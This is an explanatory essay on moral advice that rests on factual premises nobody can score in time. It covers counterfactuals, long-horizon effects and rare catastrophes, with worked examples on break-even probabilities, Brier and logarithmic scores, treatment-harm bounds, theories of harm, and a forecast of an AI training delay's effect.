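# Unscorable premises in moral advice: counterfactuals, long horizons and rare catastrophes

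## How moral advice depends on facts, and how a factual claim is scored

Moral advice tells someone what they ought to do, such as whether to report a colleague, where to leave a bequest, or how a government should spend a limited budget. People get it from friends, clergy, ethics committees and paid consultants, and increasingly from large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, as *Position* (2026) notes in a review of how researchers evaluate these models' moral reasoning. All of this advice rests partly on factual claims. Many of them are easy to check, but it is usually hard to check claims about what would have happened otherwise, what an act will do decades from now, or how likely a very rare disaster is.

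A factual premise is a claim about how the world is, was or would be, on which a moral recommendation depends. It is unscorable when nobody can measure its accuracy against outcomes in time to judge the adviser who made it. Unscorable premises matter because changing a number that nobody can check often reverses the recommendation.

### Moral premises and factual premises

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare treated a moral argument as a syllogism, a model that Foot (1958) sets out in *Moral Arguments* before attacking it. The verdict follows logically from a descriptive premise, which gives the facts (this act is stealing), and an evaluative premise (stealing is wrong). The evaluative premise is the moral premise, a claim about what matters or what is owed. Moral advice requires both premises.

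Suppose a town has money for either 1,000 preschool places or an epidemic stockpile of masks and drugs. Of the children who would fill the places, 40% would otherwise have gone without preschool. Each of these 400 children gains 0.5 units of lifetime benefit, where a unit is some common measure of how much better a life goes. The other 60% would have attended preschool somewhere anyway and, for simplicity, gain nothing. So the places yield 200 units. The stockpile saves 10,000 units if a severe epidemic comes within 20 years, and nothing otherwise.

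Suppose an adviser tells the council to buy the stockpile. This advice rests on at least two moral premises. One is that the council should choose whatever does the most expected good (the size of a benefit times its probability). Another is that a unit of benefit counts the same whoever receives it and whenever it arrives. A councillor who thinks the town owes its children schooling, however much expected good the stockpile would do, rejects the advice on moral grounds, and epidemiological evidence can't settle that disagreement.

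The factual premises that matter most are these:

- 40% of the children would otherwise have gone without preschool. This is a counterfactual claim, meaning a claim about what would have happened had something been done differently.
- Each of those children gains 0.5 units over a lifetime. This is a long-range claim, and most of the lifetime in question has not happened yet.
- A severe epidemic has some particular chance of arriving within 20 years. This concerns a rare disaster.

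Each label marks a premise's main difficulty, but the kinds overlap. The preschool and epidemic premises both involve counterfactuals, because the child's gain is relative to the life that child would have led without preschool, and the 10,000 units are relative to an epidemic for which the town had stocked no supplies.

Foot disputes the clean split between fact and value on which Hare's picture depends. Her example is the word "rude", which condemns but applies only where behaviour causes offence by indicating a lack of respect. Someone who grants that a man caused such offence cannot then deny that he was rude, and so, Foot argues, a factual premise alone can entail an evaluative conclusion. "Severe" and "benefit" similarly mix fact and evaluation. The split is still mostly usable in practice, since even on Foot's account the offence has to have occurred, and somebody can be wrong about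 whether it did. But her objection is a reason to define mixed words before checking a claim that contains them, for example by specifying how many deaths in how many months count as severe.

Philosophers disagree about how much moral disagreement is really disagreement about facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) reports that moral disputes are often observed to grow out of differing beliefs about non-moral facts. For example, people may take opposite sides on the death penalty because they disagree about its effects. Two councillors who share every moral premise can likewise disagree about the stockpile because they hold different beliefs about the facts.

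Tests of AI advisers have treated the factual and moral halves of advice unevenly. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025), which evaluates language models as moral assistants, uses separate prompts for the two. In one, the model must give the consequences of each possible action, in no more than two sentences per action. In another, it must turn a moral value into a precept that fits the case. Two sentences leave little room for a probability, or for what would have happened anyway. *Position* sorts the field's problems into whether a model's outputs reflect human values and whether the model can identify and correctly apply moral principles. Both concern moral premises. A model could do well on both and still advise the town badly because it estimated 40% when the true figure was 20%.

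### The break-even probability

Let p be the chance of a severe epidemic within 20 years. The expected benefit of the stockpile is p × 10,000 units. The preschool places yield 200 units whether an epidemic comes or not. The two options are equally good when

p × 10,000 = 200, so p = 0.02.

This 2% is the break-even probability. The council should buy the stockpile if the probability is above 2% and the preschool places if it is below. At exactly 2%, the moral premises give no reason to prefer either.

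The break-even probability depends on everything else in the case. If *a* is the share of children who would otherwise have gone without preschool and *g* is the gain to each, it equals 1,000 × *a* × *g* ÷ 10,000, or 0.1 × *a* × *g*. If *a* is only 20% rather than 40%, the places yield 100 units and the break-even probability halves to 1%. An adviser who puts the chance of an epidemic at 1.5% should therefore recommend preschool on the 40% figure and the stockpile on the 20% figure, even though her views on epidemics and ethics are the same in both cases. Halving *g* has the same effect as halving *a*. Moral premises also move the threshold. On the 40% figure, a council that counts benefits to young children double should choose the stockpile only if the chance of an epidemic is above 4%.

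Experts often quote risks by the year, so the 2% needs converting. If the yearly chance of a severe epidemic is q, the chance of getting through one year without one is 1 − q. If the risk is the same every year and the years are independent, the chance of getting through 20 of them is (1 − q)^20, and the chance of at least one epidemic is

1 − (1 − q)^20.

Setting this equal to 0.02 gives q = 1 − 0.98^(1/20) ≈ 0.00101, or about 0.1% a year. With the 1% threshold, q is about 0.05% a year.

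Dividing by 20 gives nearly the same answer for risks this small, but not for larger ones, because adding the yearly chances counts periods with more than one event more than once. The US Geological Survey (USGS), in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, gives the example of a house on land with a 1% chance of flooding each year. The chance of at least one flood over a 30-year mortgage is 26%, whereas addition would give 30%. Compounding also makes small yearly risks easy to misjudge. An adviser who says "one in a thousand" without giving the period has told the council very little, because one in a thousand per year is almost exactly the town's threshold, while one in a thousand over 20 years is about a twentieth of it.

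Analysts do this calculation for real decisions. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, multiply the probability of a successful attack by the losses it would cause and by the share of the risk that a security measure removes, then subtract the cost of the measure. Since nobody knows the attack probability with any confidence, they solve for the probability at which the measure breaks even. Secondary barriers that protect the cockpit while its door is open pay for themselves if there would be more than one otherwise successful attack every 200 years, a yearly chance of 0.5%. The US air marshal programme, which costs $1.2 billion a year, would pay for itself only if there were more than two such attacks a year.

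The unknown can also be the size of a benefit rather than a probability. In *The Limits of Quantification*, Sunstein (2014) recommends that government agencies that cannot quantify a rule's benefits ask how high those benefits would have to be to justify the costs. He calls this breakeven analysis. His opening example is a US rule requiring rear-view cameras in new vehicles. The Department of Transportation put the cost at $546 million to $620 million and the benefits it could quantify at $265 million to $396 million. To justify the cost, the benefits it could not quantify, such as sparing parents the lifelong anguish of having run over their child, would have to be worth between $150 million and $355 million.

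### Grading a probability

The council can use a break-even figure to work out what it needs to know about epidemics. It then needs a separate way to judge whether to believe an adviser who gives a probability, and a well-developed method exists for ordinary forecasts.

Suppose the adviser also says there is an 80% chance that families will have taken up at least 900 of the preschool places by 30 September. On 1 October the council counts the places taken. Let x be the probability she stated, as a number from 0 to 1, and let y be the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define the two best-known scores as follows.

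The Brier score is (x − y)², the squared distance between the forecast x and the outcome y. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Both are penalties, so lower is better, though some authors reverse the signs. If families take up 900 places, the adviser's 80% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.2² = 0.04 and a logarithmic score (with natural logarithms) of 0.22. If they do not, it gets 0.8² = 0.64 and 1.61.

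The table shows whether she could do better by stating a probability other than the 80% she believes. Each expected penalty is the average of the two possible penalties, weighted by her own belief, 0.8 and 0.2.

| She states | Brier if it happens | Brier if not | Expected Brier | Log if it happens | Log if not | Expected log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
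| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.1825 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

Stating her true belief gives the best expected score in both expected columns, and would do so with other numbers too. If she believes the probability is b and states x, her expected Brier penalty is (x − b)² + b(1 − b). The first term is zero only when x = b. The second reflects how uncertain the event is, and she can't change it. A scoring rule is proper if stating one's true belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if nothing else does equally well. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper, but the Brier penalty for a confident mistake is at most 1, while the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

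Many reasonable-looking rules fail this test. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives the absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome, as an example of an improper rule. If a forecaster believes an event is 80% likely, the expected penalty for stating a probability of x is 0.8(1 − x) + 0.2x, or 0.8 − 0.6x, which is lowest at x = 1. Stating 80% honestly gives an expected penalty of 0.32, while stating 100% gives 0.20, so the forecaster has an incentive to overstate their confidence.

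Forecasters at the US Weather Bureau, where Glenn Brier worked, could find it easier to game the verification system than to analyse the weather. Brier (1950) proposed his score to address this in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, and illustrated it with ten forecasts of rain or no rain. His version adds up the squared errors for both outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern figure. The ten forecasts scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another and said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

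That unskilled forecaster is still calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen: those given a 30% chance happened exactly 30% of the time. Calibration alone is therefore weak evidence of skill. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, pair it with sharpness, the degree to which forecasts concentrate on particular outcomes, and describe the aim as the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated. Forecasts that just repeat the long-run average are calibrated by construction but often not sharp. A proper score reflects both calibration and sharpness, which is why Brier's two forecasters scored so differently.

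To compare two advisers, one averages each adviser's scores over many forecasts and prefers the lower average. Gneiting and Raftery warn that the averages are directly comparable only if both advisers forecast the same set of situations, since some places and seasons are easier to predict than others. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of rule has to take into account what the forecasts are for.

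A cruder rule might suit a single decision. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes a family of scores that register only whether the forecast fell above or below a decision threshold. With the town's threshold at 2%, forecasts of 3% and 60% would earn the same mark, which seems fair because both lead to the stockpile. The rule is proper but not strictly proper, and it has a practical weakness here because the threshold can change. If the council learns that 20% of the children would otherwise have gone without, the threshold becomes 1%, and marks awarded at 2% don't measure how well an adviser judges which side of 1% the probability is on.

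### What scoring needs

The forecast about preschool places was easy to score, and it helps to see everything that made it so.

The claim was precise enough that nobody could dispute afterwards what "at least 900 by 30 September" meant, as they could with "strong demand". Hydrologists achieve this precision by defining a flood as a flow that equals or exceeds a stated volume at a stated gauge. The town's "severe epidemic" is not precise until someone specifies a number of deaths and a period, and the adviser and the council must also mean the same number.

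Its outcome could be observed by counting the children, but nobody can observe how many of them would have stayed at home if the town had never funded the places.

The answer also came in time. How soon an answer is needed depends on its use. A council that votes in spring and reviews its advisers each year gains nothing from an answer that arrives in 2046, when the money will have been spent and the adviser may have retired. Neither the claim about the children's lifetime gains nor the 20-year epidemic forecast can be checked soon enough for the council to use the result.

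Scoring an adviser's forecasts also requires enough comparable cases. A single forecast is almost no evidence of calibration, since an event given 80% fails to happen one time in five even when the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Over ten independent forecasts at 80%, chance alone typically moves the observed frequency by about 13 percentage points, and over a hundred by about 4. A hundred forecasts would therefore be enough to show that the events an adviser rates at 80% really happen 60% of the time, but ten might well not be. Take-up of school places, rainfall and election results can be forecast and checked often enough to provide a hundred cases, but severe epidemics are so rare that even a long run of scores is little evidence of how well an adviser predicts them.

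A claim has to meet all four conditions. The 40% figure can be as precise as anyone likes and it still fails on observability.

### Unscorable, false, meaningless, without evidence

It would be easy to slide from "nobody can score this" to something harsher. The harsher things are different claims, and usually wrong.

Being unscorable doesn't make a premise any more or less likely to be true, and an unscorable premise can still be meaningful. Once "severe" is defined, "A severe epidemic will reach this town within 20 years" is a clear claim, and people alive in 20 years will know whether it came true, but that is too late to help anyone choose between advisers today.

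The most harmful mistake is to treat an unscorable claim as one that lacks evidence. A flood with a 0.1% chance in any given year, which hydrologists call a 1,000-year flood, is about as likely as the epidemic in the town's decision. Checking that probability against outcomes on a single river would take thousands of years, but the estimate is based on measurements. USGS explains that hydrologists use the highest flow recorded at a gauge each year to estimate how often a flood of a given size should occur. They can also say how uncertain they are. For a flood with a 1% chance in any given year on the Big Piney River in Missouri, they are 90% sure that the water would reach between 20.6 and 22.85 feet. The uncertainty is larger where the record is short, and new buildings or a changing climate can make an old record misleading. People can use all of this to judge how much to trust an estimate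 without waiting for the flood.

Whether a claim can be scored also depends on circumstances. USGS runs more than 7,500 gauges, so we would expect seven or eight 1,000-year floods across them in an average year. This makes it possible to score the method used to estimate such floods, though not the estimate for any one river. Neighbouring rivers tend to flood together, so there are fewer independent cases than floods.

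A claim can also be scorable with no evidence behind it. Someone who has never looked at the town's enrolment records can announce an 80% chance that families will take up 900 places, and the council can still score that claim on 1 October.

There is some evidence for the epidemic premise. *Pandemic risk*, a paper on the expected losses from influenza pandemics, cites a modelling exercise for the insurance industry that put the yearly risk of a 1918-scale outbreak at between 0.5% and 1.0%. By the formula above, that comes to between 9.5% and 18% over 20 years, far above the town's 2%, and would make the stockpile worth roughly 950 to 1,800 expected units, compared with 200 for the preschool places. A global outbreak might largely miss the town, or the stockpile might hold the wrong drugs. The council can debate how much to lower the estimate for these reasons, but even the lower figure would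 have to fall by a factor of almost five before the preschool places were worth more.

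## Claims about what would have happened otherwise

Suppose the town funds the 1,000 preschool places and a girl called Maya takes one. The council can follow her through school and record how she does, but it can't record how she would have done if the town had bought the stockpile instead. So the claim "Maya would have stayed at home" will never have an outcome to score it against, unlike the epidemic forecast, which can eventually be scored.

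### Potential outcomes

Statisticians usually treat the problem in terms of potential outcomes, the outcomes a person would have under each of the available options. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, credits the statistician Donald Rubin with first applying the idea to causation, in 1974. Write Y_t(u) for the outcome person u would have with a treatment t, and Y_c(u) for the outcome the same person would have with the alternative c. The causal effect of the treatment on that person is

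Y_t(u) − Y_c(u).

Only one of the two outcomes occurs, so nobody can observe the difference between them. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. His example is a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. Her teacher can see her test score at the end, but not the score she would have got after a year on the standard programme. The same problem applies to countries and companies.

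Some cases, such as flicking a light switch, look like exceptions. Someone who sees the room light up is confident that it would otherwise have stayed dark, because it was dark a second earlier. Holland points out that this confidence depends on an assumption about how the room would have behaved if left alone, and that it would weaken if the light had been flickering all evening. People constantly make such assumptions and are mostly right. But Maya before preschool is a poor guide to what she would have been like a year later without it, because small children change a great deal in a year whatever anyone does.

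An effect is also relative to a particular alternative. The question "What if the town had not funded the places?" has no definite answer until someone says what the town would have done with the money instead.

Averages are easier. The average of the individual differences equals the difference between the two averages:

E(Y_t − Y_c) = E(Y_t) − E(Y_c).

Researchers can estimate the two terms on the right from different people. If the town gave out its preschool places by lottery, the share of losers who went without preschool would match, apart from chance variation, the share of winners who would have gone without it had they lost. An adviser can therefore have good evidence for the 40% figure even though nobody will ever know which children make up the 40%. Without a lottery, researchers have to compare children who differ in other ways too, but they can test such methods against trials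 that answered the same question.

### What a trial leaves open

Suppose a large randomised trial of a drug for a deadly disease finds that 50% of untreated patients die and 30% of treated patients die. These data fit a drug that saves 20% of patients and harms nobody, but they also fit many other possibilities.

Each patient would either live or die without the drug, and either live or die with it. Let *d* be the share who would die in both cases, *s* the share the drug saves (they would die without it and live with it), and *k* the share it kills (they would live without it and die with it). The rest survive in both cases. The trial supplies two equations:

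- deaths without the drug: *d* + *s* = 50%
- deaths with the drug: *d* + *k* = 30%

Subtracting gives *s* − *k* = 20%. The trial determines this difference but not *s* or *k* separately. No share can be negative, so *d* can be anything from 0% to 30%. Then *s* = 50% − *d* lies between 20% and 50%, and *k* = 30% − *d* lies between 0% and 30%.

| Die either way (*d*) | Saved (*s*) | Killed (*k*) | Survive either way |
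|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| 15% | 35% | 15% | 35% |
| 0% | 50% | 30% | 20% |

In the middle row, a patient's fate without the drug is statistically independent of their fate with it, since 30% of 50% is 15%. *Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) gives the general rule that the share saved is at least the rise in the survival rate (or zero, if survival falls) and at most the smaller of the survival rate with the drug and the death rate without it.

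Enrolling more patients would not narrow the range. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proves that even infinite data leave the share harmed undetermined, except in degenerate cases such as a drug that cures everybody. This is because a trial never shows which treated outcome and which untreated outcome belong to the same person (*Path-specific harm decomposition*, 2026). *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) shows that, without further assumptions, the limits of the range are the same if outcomes are a matter of chance rather than fixed in advance.

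Kallus shows that knowing more about the patients helps. Suppose a blood test divides them into two equal groups. In the high-risk group, 90% die untreated and 50% die treated. In the low-risk group, 10% die with or without the drug. The overall rates are still 50% and 30%. But the drug can kill at most 10% of the high-risk group, because only 10% of them would have lived without it. It can also kill at most 10% of the low-risk group, because only 10% of them die on it. The largest share of all patients that the drug could kill therefore falls from 30% to 10%.

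Mueller and Pearl also narrow the range by adding a survey of what happens when patients choose for themselves. In their invented example, 49% of men in a trial survive with a drug and 21% survive without it. Outside the trial, 70% of men choose the drug, and 70% of both choosers and avoiders survive. The surviving avoiders make up 21% of all men (30% × 70%), which accounts for every man who would survive untreated, so all the choosers would have died without the drug. The surviving choosers make up 49% of all men (70% × 70%), which accounts for every man who would survive treated, so all the avoiders would have died on the drug. The drug therefore saves 49% of men and kills 21%, though the trial alone was consistent with it killing nobody.

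Mueller and Pearl chose their figures so that the range would shrink to a single value, and *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) notes that this happens only in very special cases. The method also assumes that a man who chooses the drug would have fared the same had a trial assigned it to him. Mueller and Pearl concede that clinicians rarely rely on this assumption. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) adds that when the range shrinks to a single value, a doctor who knows which treatment a patient was inclined to choose can decide without estimating individual harm. In the example, she would let each man have what he wanted.

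### When the difference matters morally

A doctor who cares only about how many patients live doesn't need to know which row of the table is true, because treating 100 patients means 20 fewer deaths in every row. The same goes for a patient who cares only about her own survival and has no idea which group she belongs to, because her chance of dying is always 30% with the drug and 50% without it.

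But many people think killing someone is worse than failing to save someone. Suppose a death the drug causes counts *w* times as much as a death it prevents. The value of treating 100 patients is then *s* − *wk*, which equals 20 − (*w* − 1)*k* because *s* = 20 + *k*. If *w* is 2, treatment is worth 20 in the top row, 5 in the middle row and −10 in the bottom row. Treatment is then worthwhile only if *k* is below 20, and the trial can't measure *k*. The unscorable premise about *k* affects the recommendation only because the moral premise sets *w* above 1.

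Whether this extra weight is rational is disputed. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, discuss an objection based on Russian roulette. One gun kills with probability 1/6 and another with probability 1/7. If a life saved by choosing the second gun gets half the weight of a life saved by choosing the first, and the two outcomes are independent, the calculation favours the first, deadlier gun. Koch and colleagues reply that the same probabilities and weights look reasonable in a bail hearing. About 83% of defendants would avoid rearrest if a judge released them, compared with about 86% if she imposed cash bail. Under the same independence assumption, bail would prevent the rearrest of about 14% and cause the rearrest of about 12%, and a judge might well care more about the harm she causes by coercion than the harm she prevents.

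Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object that minimising harm of this kind can rank options in a circle. In their hypothetical tuberculosis case, at least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and at least two-thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switches whenever at least as many patients gain as lose would end up with a treatment worse, by her own test, than the one she started from. Sawant and Stensrud propose comparing the average value of the outcomes instead, which can't produce a circle. Koch and colleagues answer that preferences over complete sets of potential outcomes can satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, and that circles come from one way of turning those preferences into a ranking, which makes the ranking depend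 on which options are available. Their answer makes the extra weight coherent, but a doctor who uses that weight still has to guess *k*.

### Harm, credit and pre-emption

Ordinary talk of harm raises the same problem. *Harm* (Hanna, 2015) formally states the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event harms someone overall if and only if that person is worse off than they would have been had it not occurred. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), a notice of a paper by the philosopher Adam Wingårdh, calls accounts of this type dominant. If the account is right, nobody can know that an act harmed someone without knowing what would have happened otherwise. Credit also depends on what would have happened otherwise. The council may claim credit for putting 1,000 children through preschool, but 600 of them would have gone anyway. People often blame someone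 for making another person worse off, though blame usually requires more than harm, such as intention or carelessness.

The account has trouble with pre-emption, where one cause prevents another that would have had the same effect. Suppose a carer empties an old man's bank account on Monday, and a fraudster was about to empty it on Tuesday. By Wednesday the man is no poorer than he would have been without the carer's theft, so the account implies that the carer did him no lasting harm, which is hard to believe. Immerman reports in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* that this problem has led some philosophers to suggest abandoning the account, or even the notion of harm, and defends a revised version meant to avoid it. Another reply is that the theft and the planned fraud harm the man together, because he would have kept his money if there had been neither.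 This explains how he is harmed, but not why the carer in particular should be held responsible.

Besides pre-emption, the account faces Derek Parfit's non-identity problem, in which an act affects who comes to exist and so seems to leave nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) lists this among five serious objections.

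Someone advising the carer doesn't need to settle any of this. "The fraudster will take it anyway" may be true, and if so, it affects how much the old man would gain from her restraint. But if she has a duty not to steal, she has it whatever the fraudster does. An adviser can sometimes avoid an unscorable premise by relying on a moral premise that doesn't depend on it. The council can't do this because the whole case for preschool was how much good it would do.

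### Whether such claims are true at all

The standard account of what makes a claim about an unobservable alternative true comes from Robert Stalnaker's *A Theory of Conditionals* (1968) and David Lewis's *Counterfactuals* (1973). Both use possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could have gone. "If the town had not funded the places, Maya would have stayed at home" is true if, among the worlds where the town did not fund them, Maya stays at home in those most similar to the actual world.

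Stalnaker and Lewis disagree about counterfactuals when the closest possible worlds are equally similar to ours. Suppose nobody tossed a particular fair coin, and someone says that it would have landed heads if tossed. Worlds where it lands heads seem just as similar to ours as worlds where it lands tails. Stalnaker's theory selects a single closest world, and when nothing settles which world that is, he treats the claim as neither true nor false. Lewis treats it as false, along with the claim that the coin would have landed tails.

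The answer also depends on how similarity is judged. Kit Fine objected that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, the world most like ours would be one where the button failed and no war followed. Lewis replied in 1979 by ranking the criteria for similarity. Avoiding large violations of the laws of nature matters most, followed by matching the actual past for as long as possible. Rough resemblance afterwards counts for little or nothing. In practice this means changing the council's vote, leaving everything before it alone and letting later events unfold. Watson and Beckers remark that accounts like Lewis's depend heavily on the choice of similarity relation, and that scientists now mostly use potential outcomes or systems of equations instead.

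Alan Hájek has argued that most ordinary counterfactuals are false. One example is "if I had let go of this plate, it would have fallen". Modern physics seems to allow a tiny chance that the plate would have flown sideways, so it *might* not have fallen. But "it would have fallen" and "it might not have fallen" appear to contradict each other, and since the second is true, the first must be false. Almost every everyday counterfactual leaves some such chance open. Many also don't specify how the imagined change comes about, which can alter the result.

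One reply is that context determines which possibilities count. Nobody in a kitchen is considering quantum accidents, so the claim about the plate is true there, though it may stop being true once a physicist mentions them. Lewis suggested that freakish coincidences make a world less similar to ours, and others have developed this into the view that only typical worlds matter. A defender of Stalnaker can deny the contradiction by reading "might not" as expressing ignorance rather than as a claim about the closest worlds.

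Judgments about harm depend on which reply works. Peet and Pitcovski (2022) argue in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value* that if physical processes are chancy, combining the comparative account with standard theories of counterfactuals makes it wildly indeterminate whether any event was terrible for someone or very good for them. Only theories that let us ignore atypical scenarios avoid this.

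An adviser can avoid much of this problem by giving a probability. Hájek accepts that "the plate would very probably have fallen" can be true even when "the plate would have fallen" is false. The argument from small chances also doesn't affect the claim "There was a 40% chance that Maya would have stayed at home". This claim is more useful to the council than a plain "would", although it is still impossible to score.

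### Why conditional forecasts don't help

One way to try to get around the problem is to ask for a forecast for each option before the decision. In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on an event, so the price works as a forecast. A conditional market cancels the trades if its condition is not met. An official could open one market on deaths if the government requires masks and another on deaths if it doesn't, then compare the prices. Only the market whose condition is met can be scored in the usual way, against what happened.

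Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the flaw, which the blog takes from a paper by Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock. Governments are likelier to require masks when a pandemic is bad, so news of a mandate is also news about the pandemic. Some invented numbers show how large the error can be:

| Wave | Chance of this wave | Chance of a mandate in it | Deaths with mandate | Deaths without |
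|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50% | 80% | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| Mild | 50% | 20% | 16,000 | 20,000 |

The mask mandate cuts deaths by a fifth, from 100,000 to 80,000 in a severe wave and from 20,000 to 16,000 in a mild one. If there is a mandate, the chance that the wave is severe is 80%, so the right forecast is 0.8 × 80,000 + 0.2 × 16,000 = 67,200 deaths. If there is no mandate, that chance is only 20%, so the right forecast is 0.2 × 100,000 + 0.8 × 20,000 = 36,000 deaths. An official who compares these forecasts will wrongly conclude that masks nearly double the death toll. She needs to compare the expected deaths with a mandate in every case, which are 48,000, to the expected deaths with a mandate in none, which are 60,000.

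The forecasters in this example made no mistake, but they were answering a different question. Over many pandemics their conditional forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, and a proper scoring rule would reward them for it. The two questions have the same answer if the mandate is decided at random, or if the forecasters already know everything that will influence the decision, because the decision then tells them nothing new about the wave. Governments rarely decide mask mandates at random. Karger and colleagues instead propose reciprocal scoring, which grades forecasters on how well they predict other skilled forecasters' answers.

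In *Counterfactual History* (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run large forecasting tournaments, imagines forecasters who predicted before the Iraq war both what would follow an invasion and what would follow without one. He thinks their accuracy about the first would be some evidence of their accuracy about the second. The political scientist Robert Axelrod replied that skill should carry over only where the two predictions draw on the same kind of knowledge. Nobody can check how far it carries over in real history, but the US intelligence research agency IARPA has tried counterfactual forecasting in simulated worlds, where researchers can run both scenarios.

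### "It almost happened"

With no outcome to correct them, people tend to infer what would have happened from their own theories. In the early 1990s Tetlock asked experts whether the Soviet Union would still have existed if Ronald Reagan had never been president. Conservatives tended to say that it would, and liberals that it wouldn't. The answers matched ideology so closely that the question could have been an item on an ideology scale. Tetlock compares this to running experiments in which the researcher always gets to invent the control group's data.

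The two sides rarely argue about whether history could easily have gone differently. Both accept that Reagan nearly died when a gunman shot him in 1981, but they disagree about what would have followed if he had. Tetlock calls a claim that something nearly happened a "close-call counterfactual", and in *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998) he studied how professional observers of world politics use such claims. In one study, experts tended to reject close-call counterfactuals that threatened their preferred explanations of the past. In another, experts whose forecasts had failed tended to favor claims that the predicted outcome had nearly happened, because these protected their forecasts. Both tendencies were stronger among people who scored high on a measure of the need for closure and simplicity.

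Such a defence can be correct. In 1995 the voters of Quebec rejected separation from Canada by about one percentage point, and someone who had forecast a break-up was surely less mistaken than if the vote had gone 80 to 20. A Brier score gives the same penalty in either case. We should be suspicious when an expert accepts near misses as a defence of his own forecasts but dismisses them as a defence of a rival's.

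Asking people to imagine alternative outcomes can reduce hindsight bias, but it can also make them overestimate how likely those outcomes were. Tetlock reports that forecasters who imagined alternatives remembered their earlier predictions more accurately. But when he asked people to think through how the Cuban missile crisis could have turned violent, they judged too many scenarios likely, and the probabilities they assigned added up to well over 100%. An adviser who lists vivid alternatives for a client may likewise make each one seem more probable than it was.

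### A six-week delay

A recent decision about AI shows how little later observation may settle. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said on 30 November 2026 that it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to strengthen security and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human values and intentions. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay.

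The next day the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published an estimate of the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). In the group's model, the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The effect is presumably this small because the company's other research continues in the meantime. By comparison, the group estimates that waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research, throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks.

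Suppose dangerous capabilities arrive on 1 March 2029. If the estimate is right, they would have arrived on 26 or 27 February without the delay. If the delay gained a month, they would have arrived around the start of February. Everyone would see the same arrival date in both cases. Averages wouldn't help either, because nobody can randomly assign delays to a few hundred comparable AI companies. Comparing companies that chose to delay with those that didn't would have the same flaw as the mask markets, since a company is more likely to delay when it is worried about its models.

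Some inputs to the estimate are easier to check, such as whether the company's researchers kept working at full pace during the six weeks and how much later the finished model appeared. How much the 2 to 3 days matter also depends on why someone favours the delay. If the aim is to give the world more time, the case for the delay rests almost entirely on the estimate, and an adviser who believes the estimate should recommend something stronger. If the aim is to train the model under better security, the delay could be worthwhile even if it postponed nothing.

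## Effects that arrive decades later

The preschool places are worth 200 units only if each of the 400 children gains 0.5 units over a lifetime. A lottery for the places would let researchers estimate that gain, but a child who is four in 2026 won't turn 70 until 2092.

Claims about effects decades away are hard to score for three reasons. The outcome takes decades to arrive, and distant events are usually harder to predict. Grading old forecasts might let us avoid the wait, but they are often too vague or too poorly recorded to grade. These obstacles don't always occur together. Astronomers can predict an eclipse in 2092 very accurately, though nobody can score the prediction until then. Next week's lottery numbers are unpredictable, but we can check a guess as soon as they are drawn.

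Waiting decades for an outcome does harm even when the adviser is good, because the council can't tell that she is and she can't learn from her mistakes. A weather forecaster who is overconfident in March can correct herself by April, but an adviser who overestimates the lifetime effects of preschool could keep doing so for her whole career. Some questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament run to 2100, so its forecasters face the same problem. Economists try to shorten the wait with a surrogate index, which predicts the late outcome from several early ones.

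### Grading old forecasts

Luke Muehlhauser looked for past forecasts of ten years or more to help the grantmaker Open Philanthropy decide how far to rely on such forecasts. He concluded in its report *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that it is hard to learn much from the past ones.

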